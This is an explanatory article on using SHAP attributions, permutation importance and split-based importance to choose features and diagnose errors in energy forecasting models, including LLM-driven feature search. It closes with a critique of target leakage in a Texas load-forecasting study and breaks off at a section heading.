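# Explaining forecasting models to build better features and find forecast errors

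## What do a global summary and a per-forecast breakdown tell you?

A forecasting model estimates future values of a series, such as a region's hourly electricity demand, from information available at the time of the forecast. Many accurate models are too large for a person to understand by reading them. A gradient-boosted tree model, for instance, adds up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. Explanation methods show which inputs drive a model's output. A global summary scores every input over a long run of forecasts, usually as a ranked list. A per-forecast breakdown splits one forecast into an amount for each input. Forecasters use both to decide which inputs to keep and to look for the cause of a bad forecast.

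Both kinds of explanation treat the model as a regression on a table. Each row is one moment to forecast, each column is one input, or feature, and the model predicts a number from each row. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual features: past values of the series (lag features), averages or maxima over a recent window, the hour, weekday and month, holiday flags, and outside series such as weather or promotions.

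The horizon is how far ahead of the last known data a forecast reaches. With data up to time T, a forecast for time T + h has horizon h, so a day-ahead model of hourly data produces one forecast for each h from 1 to 24. The horizon limits which features a model can use. At 24 hours ahead, the load one hour before the target hour is not yet known, and the weather in the target hour is available only as a forecast. According to *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026), many published solar "forecasts" ignore this limit. These models map the sunlight measured in an hour to a plant's output in the same hour, which can fill gaps in a record but is no use for planning. Explaining such a model reveals little about a day-ahead model, which has to use forecast sunlight, including its errors.

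*Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library Darts, uses a linear model to forecast the next 24 hours of Zurich's electricity consumption. The model's inputs are the past 24 hours of consumption, plus the hour of day and weekday for each hour being forecast. Even this model has 72 features, and each of the 24 forecast hours has its own breakdown.

### One forecast as a sum

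Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the per-forecast breakdown its now standard form and named it SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here f is the model, x is the row of feature values for this forecast, and M is the number of features. The base value φ₀ is the model's average forecast over a reference dataset, often the training data. Each φⱼ is an attribution, which is how much feature j moves this forecast above or below the base value, in the forecast's units.

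The attributions are Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to share out the winnings of a group whose members contribute unequally and depend on one another. In a forecast the features take the place of the members. The calculation needs a number v(S) for every subset S of the features, namely the forecast to expect from knowing only the values in S. Then

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

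F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature j. The bracket is the change in the expected forecast when feature j is added to S. The fraction in front is a weight, in which |S| is the number of features in S and ! denotes a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The M features can be revealed one at a time in M! orders, and in |S|!(M − |S| − 1)! of them the features revealed before j are exactly those in S. The weight is the share of orders in which this happens, so φⱼ is the average change from adding feature j over all orders.

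Suppose a model forecasts load from two features, temperature and yesterday's load. The expected forecast is 1,000 MW when neither feature is known, 1,060 MW when only the temperature is known, and 1,080 MW when only yesterday's load is known. When both are known, it equals the actual forecast, 1,180 MW.

| Order | Temperature adds (MW) | Yesterday's load adds (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 60 | 120 |
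| Yesterday's load first | 100 | 80 |
| Average | 80 | 100 |

The breakdown is 1,000 + 80 + 100 = 1,180 MW. The two orders give different contributions because the features interact. Separately they add 60 and 80 MW, but together they add 180 MW, which is 40 MW more than the sum. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 20 MW of that extra amount. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) defines SHAP interaction values, a more detailed breakdown that keeps the interaction separate. In this example, they form a two-by-two grid with 60 and 80 on the diagonal and 20 in each of the other cells.

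A single order would also give amounts that add up to the forecast, but a uniqueness theorem that Lundberg and Lee adapted from game theory supports averaging over orders. Given v, only the Shapley values have the additive form and meet three conditions. The amounts sum exactly to the forecast (local accuracy). A feature whose presence changes nothing gets zero (missingness). A feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's added contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are (consistency).

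Shortcuts break the consistency condition. One older heuristic for trees, the Saabas method, follows a row down a tree and credits each split's feature with the change in the average output at that split. This considers the features in only one order, so in the example temperature would get 60 if the tree split on it first and 100 if it split on it last. The amounts still add up, but Lundberg and colleagues constructed small trees in which making the model depend more on a feature lowered its Saabas credit. They also showed that splits near the root, which are often the most important, get too little credit.

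For a linear model with independent features the long sum collapses to φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), the coefficient times the distance of the feature from its average. If load rises by 8 MW for every degree of cold, and today is ten degrees colder than the reference average, temperature's attribution is 80 MW. (The 2017 paper gives the base value in this case as the model's intercept, which is right only if every feature averages zero. In general it is the forecast at the average inputs.)

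The theorem doesn't specify a removal rule, which is a way of filling in the features outside S. Most models need a complete row, so "the forecast to expect from knowing only the values in S" is undefined until the analyst chooses a rule. The choice matters a great deal when features are correlated.

### From many breakdowns to a ranking

To get a global ranking, an analyst computes the breakdown for many forecasts and averages the size of each feature's amounts, ignoring their sign:

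$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_j(x_i)|$$

N is the number of forecasts and xᵢ is the input row for the i-th forecast. The formula drops the sign of each contribution because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. For a linear model, each feature's signed contributions cancel completely, averaging zero over the reference data.

This mean absolute SHAP value is easy to read because it has the same units as the forecast. Khan and colleagues computed it for a 16.32 kW solar plant in Porto, using a boosted-tree model that forecast each hour of the next day. Over 3,609 daylight hours, the forecast sunlight for the hour moved the model's output by an average of 2.10 kW. Clear-sky sunlight, which is what would arrive without clouds, moved it by 0.55 kW, and forecast low cloud cover moved it by 0.34 kW.

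A global ranking averages over situations in which a feature's importance can differ. In Porto, the importance of low cloud was 0.45 kW in winter and 0.26 kW in summer. Importance can also vary with the forecast horizon, as in the Zurich tutorial, where the order of the top lags differs between 12 and 24 hours ahead. For a multi-horizon model, it is usually worth making a separate ranking for each horizon.

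### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot shows the breakdown of one forecast. It starts at the bottom with the base value, and each row above moves the running total right (red) or left (blue) until it reaches the forecast. The load example would start at 1,000 MW and have red bars of 80 MW and 100 MW. By default, the SHAP package for Python draws at most ten rows and combines the features with the smallest contributions into one of them, so 63 of the Zurich model's 72 features would share a single bar.

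Each bar shows how much one feature's value contributed to one forecast, but it is easy to misread as the effect of increasing that value. The *waterfall plot* page in SHAP's documentation explains a model that predicts whether people earned over 50,000 dollars a year. For one person, a capital gain of 2,174 dollars sharply lowers the predicted chance. The plot doesn't show whether a larger gain would lower it further. That requires a plot across many people, which shows that the model predicts a lower chance for people with a small capital gain than for people with none.

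The beeswarm plot shows the breakdowns of many forecasts together. Each feature has a row, and each forecast is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour is the value of the feature (red for high, blue for low). Dots pile up where many forecasts have similar attributions. In the Zurich model, at 12 hours ahead, the red dots for recent consumption lie on the right, which means high recent consumption raises the forecast. A bar chart of mean absolute attributions would show the average size of this effect but not its direction.

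A dependence plot shows a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. For a linear model, the dots form a straight line. A Darts plot of consumption 13 steps back against its attribution in the 12-hour-ahead forecast shows such a line. Its steep slope makes sense because that lag is the same clock hour on the previous day. In other plots, the dots often spread vertically because the feature interacts with another one, so the same value has different attributions on different occasions. Colouring the dots by a second feature can help identify the interaction. In Lundberg and colleagues' model of mortality risk, a systolic blood pressure of 180 added more risk for younger people than for older ones. In Porto, the sunlight curve rose almost steadily, but among hours with little forecast sunlight, the cloudier ones had less negative attributions. Khan and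 colleagues suggest that the model may be correcting a weather forecast that underestimates sunlight under cloud.

### When an average hides a feature

Mean absolute SHAP tends to rank features that matter a little every day above features that matter a lot on a few days. Suppose a load model subtracts 150 MW on ten public holidays a year and does nothing else with the holiday flag. With the whole year as reference data, the flag's attribution is about −146 MW on each holiday and +4 MW on each of the other 355 days, because the holidays slightly lower the yearly average. Its mean absolute value is 8 MW. A weekday feature that moves every forecast by 20 MW ranks well above it, even though the holiday flag's attribution is about seven times as large on the ten holidays, when the forecast is most likely to go wrong.

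The beeswarm would show this as a small clump of dots far to the left. Sorting by a different statistic can also move it up the list. In the income model on SHAP's *scatter plot* page, age has the largest mean absolute value, but capital gain has the largest single value and the largest 95th percentile. The page recommends the percentile because it is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. That advice needs care in forecasting. Ten days are under 3% of a year, so the 95th percentile for the holiday flag is only 4 MW, and the flag drops even lower than before.

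The original demonstration used medical data, with a mortality model covering 14,407 people and 79 features. Many laboratory values had low average importance but long tails toward higher risk. For a few people, an out-of-range test dominated the prediction.

### Permutation importance and split-based importance

Mean absolute SHAP measures how much a feature moves the forecasts. It doesn't use the actual outcomes, so a feature can rank highly without improving accuracy. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* guide describes scoring the fitted model on a dataset, shuffling the values in one column, scoring the model again, and repeating the shuffle several times. The feature's importance is the average drop in score. The guide recommends using held-out data, because a feature that matters on the training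 rows but not on new ones is a sign of overfitting. It also warns that a feature of little importance to a bad model may be very important to a good one.

The Porto study computed both measures for the same model:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP (kW) | Permutation importance (kW of added error) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast sunlight, hourly mean | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| Clear-sky sunlight | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Low cloud fraction | 0.34 | 0.15 |
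| Day of year (cosine) | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Solar elevation | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Output at the same hour two days before | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two rankings agree on the order, but the permutation scores shrink much faster down the list, probably mostly because independent errors combine as squares. The model's root mean square error is 11.79% of capacity, or about 1.92 kW, so a shuffle that disturbs the forecast by 0.5 kW raises the error only to √(1.92² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.98 kW, a rise of 0.06 kW. A feature the model relies on can therefore have a tiny permutation score, because its effect on the forecast is small compared with the model's existing error. Shuffling can also make correlated features look unimportant, because the model can recover much of the information lost from one feature by using a near-copy.

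Tree libraries also offer split-based importance, which they calculate during training. The simplest version counts how often the trees split on a feature. The usual version, called gain or impurity decrease, adds up how much each split on the feature reduced the training error. The scikit-learn guide warns that because the score comes from training data, an overfitted model can give high importance to a feature with no predictive value on new data. It also warns that the score favours features with many distinct values, which offer the algorithm more places to split. In a load model, this favours temperature over a holiday flag, which has only two values. Lundberg and colleagues add that gain credits features in the one order that each tree happens to use, so it shares the inconsistency of the Saabas method. Split-based importance is the weakest of the three rankings for choosing features,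 though it is often the first one a forecaster sees.

### Why tree models are cheap to explain

Computing the Shapley formula directly requires v(S) for every subset, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. The 72 features of the Zurich example have about 4.7 × 10²¹. Methods that work for any model therefore sample subsets, which adds some noise. TreeSHAP, the algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees*, avoids sampling by using the structure of a decision tree, in which a row passes through a chain of splits to a leaf that holds a number. Where a split tests an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. It makes one pass down the tree and records, for each leaf, what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach it. This is enough because the Shapley weight of a subset depends only on its size. The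 work for one forecast falls from the order of TLM2ᴹ steps to the order of TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. Summing the attributions from each tree gives those for the whole ensemble. In 2019 the same researchers estimated that sampling with comparable precision on their kidney-disease data would have taken almost two days of processor time, and over three years for the interaction values.

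Two versions of SHAP are common. Path-dependent SHAP uses the training counts stored in the tree, as above, while background SHAP averages over an explicit reference dataset and can take a lot of computation (*Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, 2026). XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree library, includes the path-dependent version. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that the SHAP package caps the background version at 100 reference rows. Both papers offer faster algorithms. In hourly data, 100 rows amount to only about four days, so it matters a lot whether they come from one week or from the whole year.

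Because TreeSHAP is fast, analysts also use tree models to explain other models. Raykar and colleagues explain any forecasting model, even one with no feature table, by running it on past data and training an XGBoost copy to reproduce its forecasts from lag, calendar and holiday features. They then apply TreeSHAP to the copy. The breakdown is only as good as the match between the copy's forecasts and the original's, so an analyst should measure that match first.

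### A description of the model, relative to a reference

Attributions describe how a fitted model arrives at its output. In the load example, yesterday's load gets 100 MW, but this doesn't mean that cutting yesterday's load by switching off a factory would have lowered today's demand by that amount. Yesterday's load helps predict today's because it reflects habits and weather that persist. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that most attribution methods compute associations, which can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

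The Porto model shows that a feature's importance can change a lot even when the plant does not. Khan and colleagues removed four sunlight features that largely duplicated others, including clear-sky sunlight, and retrained the model. The error rose only from 11.79% to 11.85% of capacity, but the importance of solar elevation, the height of the sun, rose from 0.12 kW to 0.76 kW, making it the second most important feature. The model depends on how much sun is possible at a given hour, and either clear-sky sunlight or solar elevation can provide that information. Permutation importance has the same problem because it also scores one fitted model.

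A global ranking depends on which forecasts are averaged, and a breakdown depends on the reference dataset that sets its base value. In the earlier linear model, where each degree of cold adds 8 MW, temperature contributes 80 MW to the forecast for a 0°C January day if the reference is a whole year averaging 10°C, but only 8 MW if the reference is other January days averaging 1°C. Both amounts are correct. The first explains why demand will be higher than on an average day of the year, and the second why it will be higher than on an average January day. The second is usually more useful to an operator who already knows it is winter. If the analyst doesn't choose a reference, the software uses a default. Darts uses the training data by default, but its tutorial uses the final test week instead, so the base value there is the average forecast for a few days in late August. Sarpong and Commey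 want studies to report the reference alongside the attributions, because otherwise readers can't tell whether 8 MW means that temperature has a small effect or that the day was compared with similarly cold days.

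## How can an explanation suggest a feature to add or drop?

An attribution shows what a fitted model does with the features it already has. Whether another set of features would forecast better is a separate question, and only retraining can settle it. Forecasters therefore use explanations to decide what to try next, in a loop:

1. Train a starting model on a plain set of features, such as a few lags, the calendar and the temperature forecast.
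2. Rank the features over a validation period, which comes after the training data.
3. Rank them again over only the hours or days in that period with the largest errors, and compare the two lists.
4. Form a hypothesis about what the model lacks, for instance any measure of how long a heatwave has lasted.
5. Build a feature that would supply it, using only information available when the forecast must be made.
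6. Retrain and compare the errors out-of-sample.
7. Ablate, by retraining without each new feature in turn, and keep the features whose removal raises the error.

The final score has to come from a test period, a last stretch of data left untouched until the end. Validation data can't supply it because each pass through the loop keeps whatever did well on those days, partly by luck, so the validation error falls below the error to expect on new data. In *ELATE*, Murray, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) automated the loop for seven forecasting tasks, reserving the last 10% of the dates for testing and the 10% before that for validation. On two of the tasks, the features still overfitted the validation period.

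Retraining also adds noise. Neural networks start from random weights, so two runs on the same data end with different errors. Van Zyl, Ye and Naidoo (2024), in *Harnessing eXplainable artificial intelligence for feature selection in time series energy forecasting*, trained ten models for each feature set they tested. Without repeated runs, a forecaster can't tell a half-percent gain from luck.

Their study also shows why the worst days need their own ranking of inputs. A neural network forecast Panama's hourly electricity demand a day ahead from 65 inputs. On Labour Day 2019, a Wednesday when demand looked like a weekend's, the holiday flag had the largest average attribution. It came sixth in the overall ranking, which averaged 100 random samples from the test year. Panama has 22 holidays a year, so 100 random days would include about six.

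*On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports mean absolute SHAP values separately for holidays and ordinary days. It combines the inputs into five or six groups, such as four stretches of past values plus the calendar, so that exact SHAP values require evaluating only 32 or 64 subsets per forecast. Because of this grouping, the values don't show which lag within a stretch matters.

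Some of the worst days will be due to freak events, such as a blackout, that no feature could have helped predict. A hypothesis is worth building on if it fits several bad days.

### From a pattern to a feature

When a few lags lead the importance ranking, adding more features from the past may help. If a day-ahead load model relies on the load 24 hours earlier, good candidates are the load 48 and 168 hours earlier and the average load at the same hour over the past week. The average is useful because a single day's load is noisy. If the noise is independent from day to day, averaging seven days shrinks it by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. But the average reacts slowly when underlying demand changes, so the model usually needs the recent lag as well.

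Attributions can locate the right lag in favourable conditions. *TempShap* (2026) uses synthetic series in which the target depends on one feature about 9 steps back and another about 17 steps back. Scores for each combination of feature and time step peaked sharply at both lags, while a method that scores groups of inputs gave a flat profile. The features were independent from one step to the next, so only the values at those two lags helped predict the target. With hourly load, the value 23 hours ago is nearly as informative as the value 24 hours ago, so the scores will peak less sharply.

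Vertical spread in a dependence plot indicates an interaction, which suggests adding a combined feature. If temperature interacts with the hour, for example, a feature that combines temperature with working hours is worth trying. A boosted-tree model whose plot shows the spread already captures the interaction, so an explicit feature mostly replaces the many small steps it uses to approximate a product or ratio. A linear model can't represent the interaction without a combined feature, and its own dependence plot won't show the interaction. The analyst can look for the spread in a tree model trained on the same data and then add the combined feature to the linear model.

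In *MedFeat*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes this difference into account when adding features to clinical prediction models. For predicting hospital discharge, the new features raised a standard accuracy score (the area under the ROC curve) by 2.7% for a logistic regression but only 0.4% for XGBoost.

A calendar feature with the largest attributions on extreme days is often a proxy for missing weather data. For example, if month and hour have the largest attributions in a load model on the hottest afternoons, the model is probably using "late afternoon in July" as a substitute for heat. It will then forecast too little load in a heatwave because it has learned the load of an average July. The first feature to add is the forecast temperature for the target hour, followed by the average temperature of the previous two or three days, since buildings hold heat.

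A weather feature can also stand in for something else. Zhang (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Time Series Forecasting*, explained models of fine-particle pollution in Beijing and found that low temperatures raised the forecast, probably because the city's winter heating burns fossil fuel. A flag for the heating season might then do better than temperature alone, particularly on a cold day before the heating comes on. The link to heating is a guess from domain knowledge, and the plot is equally consistent with other causes.

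### Allotting lags by importance: FI-SHAP

Zhang also tested whether importance is a good guide to how many lags each input deserves. The method, FI-SHAP, multiplies a feature's SHAP value by its share of the tree model's built-in importance (FI), which is based on gain:

$$\varphi_j = \phi_j \times \frac{FI_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{p} FI_i}$$

Here φⱼ is the ordinary SHAP value and p is the number of features. The products no longer add up to the forecast, so FI-SHAP can rank features but can't split the forecast into their contributions. It also exaggerates differences, so a feature that is three times as important as another on both measures gets a score nine times as high.

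The procedure trains a model without lags, turns each feature's score into a share of the total, and hands out N lag features in proportion. With N = 30, an input with two thirds of the importance gets 20 lags. The control arm gives every input the same number. Zhang ran the comparison on 34 days of quarter-hourly data from 44 solar inverters at two plants in India, with a separate model of about 3,000 rows for each inverter. Averaging the published R² scores over the 22 inverters at each plant gives the following. (An R² of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than always forecasting the mean.)

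| How the lags were shared out | Plant 1, XGBoost | Plant 1, LightGBM | Plant 2, XGBoost | Plant 2, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lags | 0.937 | 0.878 | 0.344 | −0.185 |
| Equally | 0.941 | 0.901 | 0.439 | 0.155 |
| By built-in importance | 0.944 | 0.906 | 0.505 | 0.284 |
| By SHAP | 0.945 | 0.912 | 0.495 | 0.309 |
| By FI-SHAP | 0.946 | 0.919 | 0.525 | 0.316 |

Every importance measure beat equal shares in every column, which is decent evidence that the ranking carries information about lags. The evidence for mixing the two measures is weaker. For XGBoost at plant 1, FI-SHAP and plain SHAP are nearly tied. For LightGBM at the same plant, more than half of FI-SHAP's gain over equal shares came from two of the 22 inverters. Plant 2's data contain many anomalies, and its forecasts remained poor whatever the lags. Zhang's procedure also tries every N up to a maximum and keeps the best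 result, which makes every method with lags look better than it is unless N is chosen using data from outside the test period.

### A driver the model has never seen

An explanation scores only the features the model already has. If a new data centre adds 50 MW to a town's load and no feature records it, each breakdown still adds up exactly to the forecast, with no entry for the data centre. The omission shows up in the errors, as the forecasts suddenly run 50 MW too low. After a while the errors shrink, because the lagged loads start to include the data centre's demand, and the explanation attributes that demand to the lags. Someone has to notice the shift in the errors and think of a reason for it.

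You can test a suggested feature before retraining the model by checking whether it correlates with the forecast errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated this check in *When Do Corrective Features Help?* for six large pretrained forecasting models on six datasets. Their system proposes features and accepts one only if its rank correlation with the remaining validation error passes a threshold and it doesn't nearly duplicate a feature already accepted. A small tree model then uses the accepted features to adjust the forecast.

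Most of the useful guesses came from a language model that had read a description of the data. For German electricity prices, it proposed dividing renewable generation by total load, two inputs already in the data. This ratio matched the forecast errors because it captures how plentiful wind and sun push prices down. An automatic search over roughly 600,000 combinations of the same columns added little, as did three existing feature-building systems that went through the same acceptance test.

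The average cut in error ranged from 27% for one of the weakest forecasters to 6% for one of the strongest. Part of this gain arose because the researchers had withheld all outside inputs from the forecasters. On the retail datasets, supplying those inputs produced much of the improvement. Where the errors had no stable structure left, as in the weekly sales of the M5 forecasting competition, no source of features reliably helped.

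### Dropping low-ranked features

Importance scores can also help an analyst decide which features to drop. The analyst ranks the features, removes those at the bottom, retrains, and stops when the error begins to rise. This takes much less computation than searching through subsets of features, which requires training a new model for every subset. Removing features in small batches is safer than removing many at once, because the importance of the remaining features changes after each removal. ELATE first removes one of every pair of features whose correlation exceeds 0.9, then repeatedly discards the 10% with the lowest SHAP importance.

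Features with low importance can often be dropped with little loss of accuracy. Luo, Bäck and van Stein (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering*, removed every added feature with less than 5% of the total attribution. For each combination of method and language model they tested, accuracy changed by at most 0.01 on at least 15 of 21 datasets. Zhang started from 100 lags of a single series and pruned them by importance, choosing the cutoff on validation data. Accuracy improved on road traffic, temperature and egg sales, but not on solar output. Pruning by FI-SHAP worked best, while LightGBM's built-in importance gave no satisfactory gain.

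Still, a low rank doesn't prove that a feature is useless. The holiday flag is the clearest example, since it has no effect on most days. Near-duplicate features share credit, so both can fall below the cut-off even though the model needs one of them. Ablation can also make a needed feature look useless. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that removing one of two correlated features barely changes the refitted model's accuracy, because the other compensates. The remedy is to remove both together as well as each alone.

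Dropping features below an importance threshold can remove useful ones. Shares of importance sum to 100%, so at most 20 features can each have a 5% share, however many are useful. A feature may also be useful only in combination with one that doesn't exist yet. Murray and colleagues give the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared. A search that builds it one step at a time may discard height squared before creating the ratio.

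In the Panama study, van Zyl and colleagues tested feature selection directly by comparing SHAP with Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition that works only on convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small filters along each input series and record where each filter responds. Grad-CAM measures how strongly those responses affect the forecast and keeps only the positive effects. It needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it ranked all 65 inputs in 59 seconds, while SHAP took 93 minutes.

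The researchers trained on 2015 to 2018, tested on 2019, and retrained the network on the inputs ranked highest by SHAP or Grad-CAM, using fewer each time. Dropping half the inputs improved accuracy with either ranking. Forecasts were best with the top ten inputs from either list, and training was about ten times as fast. Between 10 and 33 inputs, SHAP's choices generally gave lower errors that varied less from run to run. With only three or five inputs, Grad-CAM's choices were better, because the SHAP list no longer included the holiday flag, which SHAP had ranked sixth. Removing that flag probably caused the sharpest loss of accuracy on the SHAP list.

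Grad-CAM made the opposite mistake and ranked the calendar year second, although the year added little and made the forecasts less stable. One plausible reason is that the value 2019 did not appear in the training data. Grad-CAM also has trouble with the effect of a holiday on the day itself, because holidays lower demand and the method ignores negative effects.

The design made it easier for both methods to do well. The researchers ranked the inputs on the same test year they used to score the chosen inputs, and their "future" weather was the recorded weather shifted forward, which is equivalent to a perfect weather forecast. They didn't test a simple statistical filter or a random choice of inputs as a control, so the experiment can't show that an explanation was necessary.

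Other work suggests that a simple method is often enough. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods, including random choice, on 71 real datasets. Selecting features by a tree model's built-in importance was among the most accurate methods, despite the flaws of split-based scores. Methods that search through subsets were slow and ranked near the bottom, though a one-hour limit on each selection put them at a disadvantage. The benchmark didn't include SHAP or time series. *Adaptive Protection* compared SHAP with the model's built-in coefficients and found that they tied in the vast majority of tests.

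### When a language model proposes the features

Forecasters can run the loop by hand, as in a study of electricity load in Texas, or have a language model propose the features. ELATE prompts a language model to write Python code for new features, scores each feature by how well it predicts the target, and includes the scores in later prompts. Once there are 100 features, a SHAP filter cuts them to 50, and the new set replaces the old one only if it forecasts the validation period better. Murray and colleagues added this check because the features with the highest SHAP values may not be the best set.

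The controls make ELATE more informative than a simple before-and-after test. These are average cuts in root mean square error relative to the original features, calculated from the published results:

| Version | All seven tasks | Without influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| Same score for every feature | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Significance tests instead of the scores and SHAP filter | 2.2% | 6.2% |
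| One request to the language model, no loop | −5.0% | 1.7% |

The influenza series has only 965 rows and strongly affects the averages, so the right-hand column is the fairer comparison. Giving every feature the same score halves the gain, which supports feeding importance back to the language model. But those scores measure each feature's statistical link with the target and aren't SHAP values. The researchers avoided SHAP there because its values change whenever another feature is added. The closest test of SHAP itself is the version with significance tests, whose disadvantage shrinks to two percentage points without influenza. No version improved the forecasts of daily stock returns.

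Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of SHAP more cleanly, on 22 tabular datasets that were not forecasting tasks. Their system labels each generated feature "keep", "refine" or "replace" according to its share of the attribution, lists the strongest interactions, and adds this report to the next prompt. The control runs the same search without the report. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the code, the search needed an average of 53 programs with the report and 97 without it to match the final validation score of *LLM-FE* (2025), an earlier system whose prompts show only code and scores. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it needed 61 and 131.

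The saved prompts show that GPT-3.5 gained nothing because the labels had no effect on what it wrote. It recreated 39% of the features marked "keep" and 36% of those marked "replace". Haiku recreated 68% of the "keep" features and 3.5% of the "replace" features. When the researchers hid the labels, Haiku retained both kinds at about the same rate, so a good language model would not have picked the same features without them.

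Accuracy on held-out data hardly changed. With the report, Haiku did better than the control on five datasets, worse on two and the same on the rest. Accuracy levelled off within the first 25 programs, so better features had little room to improve it on these datasets. In MedFeat, removing SHAP from the loop lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 4.5%. The standard deviation between data splits was about 4%, so the effect is suggestive at best. Zhang, Li and colleagues also warn that the importance order can change from split to split when features are strongly correlated.

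Halving the number of attempts saves little money for a system that can run 200 programs overnight. It could matter more to a forecaster who retrains a large model by hand and has time to try perhaps ten ideas, but none of these experiments tested that case.

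## Did SHAP-guided features improve a Texas load forecast?

In *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region*, Bhupatiraju and Ahn (2025) ran the loop by hand on hourly electricity demand. They reported that their new features cut the error of an XGBoost model by three quarters, a much larger gain than the automated systems achieved. Most of that gain probably has little to do with SHAP, because one of the new features, according to its published formula, contains the load the model is supposed to forecast.

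The study covers the South Central zone of ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs most of the state's grid and employs Ahn. Singh (2025) reports in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models for ERCOT's Short-Term Load Forecasting* that the zone's load averaged about 7,500 MW from 2019 to early 2024 and peaked at nearly 14,900 MW. Bhupatiraju and Ahn trained their models on data from 2016 to 2023 and tested them on data from 2024. Their weather data came from Austin, San Antonio, Round Rock and San Marcos, weighted by population.

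### The diagnosis and the new features

The tree models started with calendar features (such as weekday and month), daily temperatures, and the load 24 and 168 hours earlier. Month and weekday dominated XGBoost's global feature ranking. The forecasts were too low at the peaks, which come early on winter mornings and late on summer afternoons. Bhupatiraju and Ahn attributed the low forecasts to the month feature. January load has usually been modest, so a model that relies on the month forecasts modest January load even in a severe freeze.

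This diagnosis is plausible. In Singh's data for the zone, an average August hour has about 2,860 MW more load than an average January hour, and the month doesn't indicate whether a particular January day is freezing. But the diagnosis fits only some of the models. In the linear regression, recent loads ranked highest and calendar features contributed far less.

SHAP also provided only part of the diagnosis. The researchers found that the forecasts were too low at the peaks by comparing them with actual load, which needs no explanation method. They made these comparisons on the 2024 test year and describe no separate validation period, so the final errors are somewhat lower than they would be on new data.

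The main additions to the XGBoost model were:

- `load_spike_vs_mean`, the gap between the current load and its 24-hour average, as a share of that average
- `temp_spike_vs_mean`, the same kind of ratio for the day's maximum and average temperatures
- `tmax_roll_max_72`, the highest temperature in the past three days
- `CDD_x_hour`, which multiplies cooling degree days (how far the day's average temperature exceeds a baseline) by the hour
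- `lag_24_x_hour`, which multiplies the load 24 hours earlier by the hour
- flags for Mondays and for days whose maximum temperature is above the 95th percentile

The table gives the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual load.

| Model | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 5.37% | 4.74% | 12% |
| XGBoost | 3.15% | 0.79% | 75% |
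| LightGBM | 5.26% | 0.91% | 83% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures, 3.21% for the starting XGBoost error and 0.98% for the final LightGBM error, but the differences are too small to matter here.

### A feature that contains the answer

Let L be the load in the hour being forecast and m the average load over the 24 hours before it. The published formula for the spike feature is

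$$s = \frac{L - m}{m + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator presumably guards against division by zero. The 24-hour average is itself an input to the model, under the name `load_roll_mean_24`. With both s and m in the row, anyone can rearrange the formula to get

$$L = m + s(m + 1)$$

Suppose the average is 9,000 MW and the load turns out to be 10,350 MW. Then s = 1,350 / 9,001 ≈ 0.14998. The two columns together give the exact load, since 9,000 + 0.14998 × 9,001 ≈ 10,350.

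The equation would still have only one unknown even if the average inside the formula included the current hour. That average would differ from m by (L − L₂₄)/24, where L₂₄, the load 24 hours earlier, is also an input.

LightGBM's version of the feature divides by a standard deviation instead: s = (L − m)/(σ + ε), where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the load over 168 hours and ε is a tiny constant. Rearranging gives L = m + s(σ + ε), and the paper lists both m and σ among its engineered features.

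A tree model only approximates the result of this algebra. It splits the ranges of s and m into many small boxes and learns the average load in each. The model could therefore have an error of 0.79% even if a feature completely reveals the load.

Bhupatiraju and Ahn split their data by date, and they shifted the 24-hour average back by an hour to prevent leakage. These usual safeguards don't fix the spike column. Its 2024 values come from the actual 2024 load, so the model receives the answer during the test as well. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leakage in biomedical models, notes that a predictor carrying direct information about the outcome can cause leakage even with a well-designed split.

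All of this follows from the printed formula. The code might have used an earlier load in place of L, and we would have to read it to be sure, but the paper's wording suggests it didn't. The researchers describe their rolling averages as shifted by an hour, while their description of the spike feature refers to the "current load".

### The linear model as a partial control

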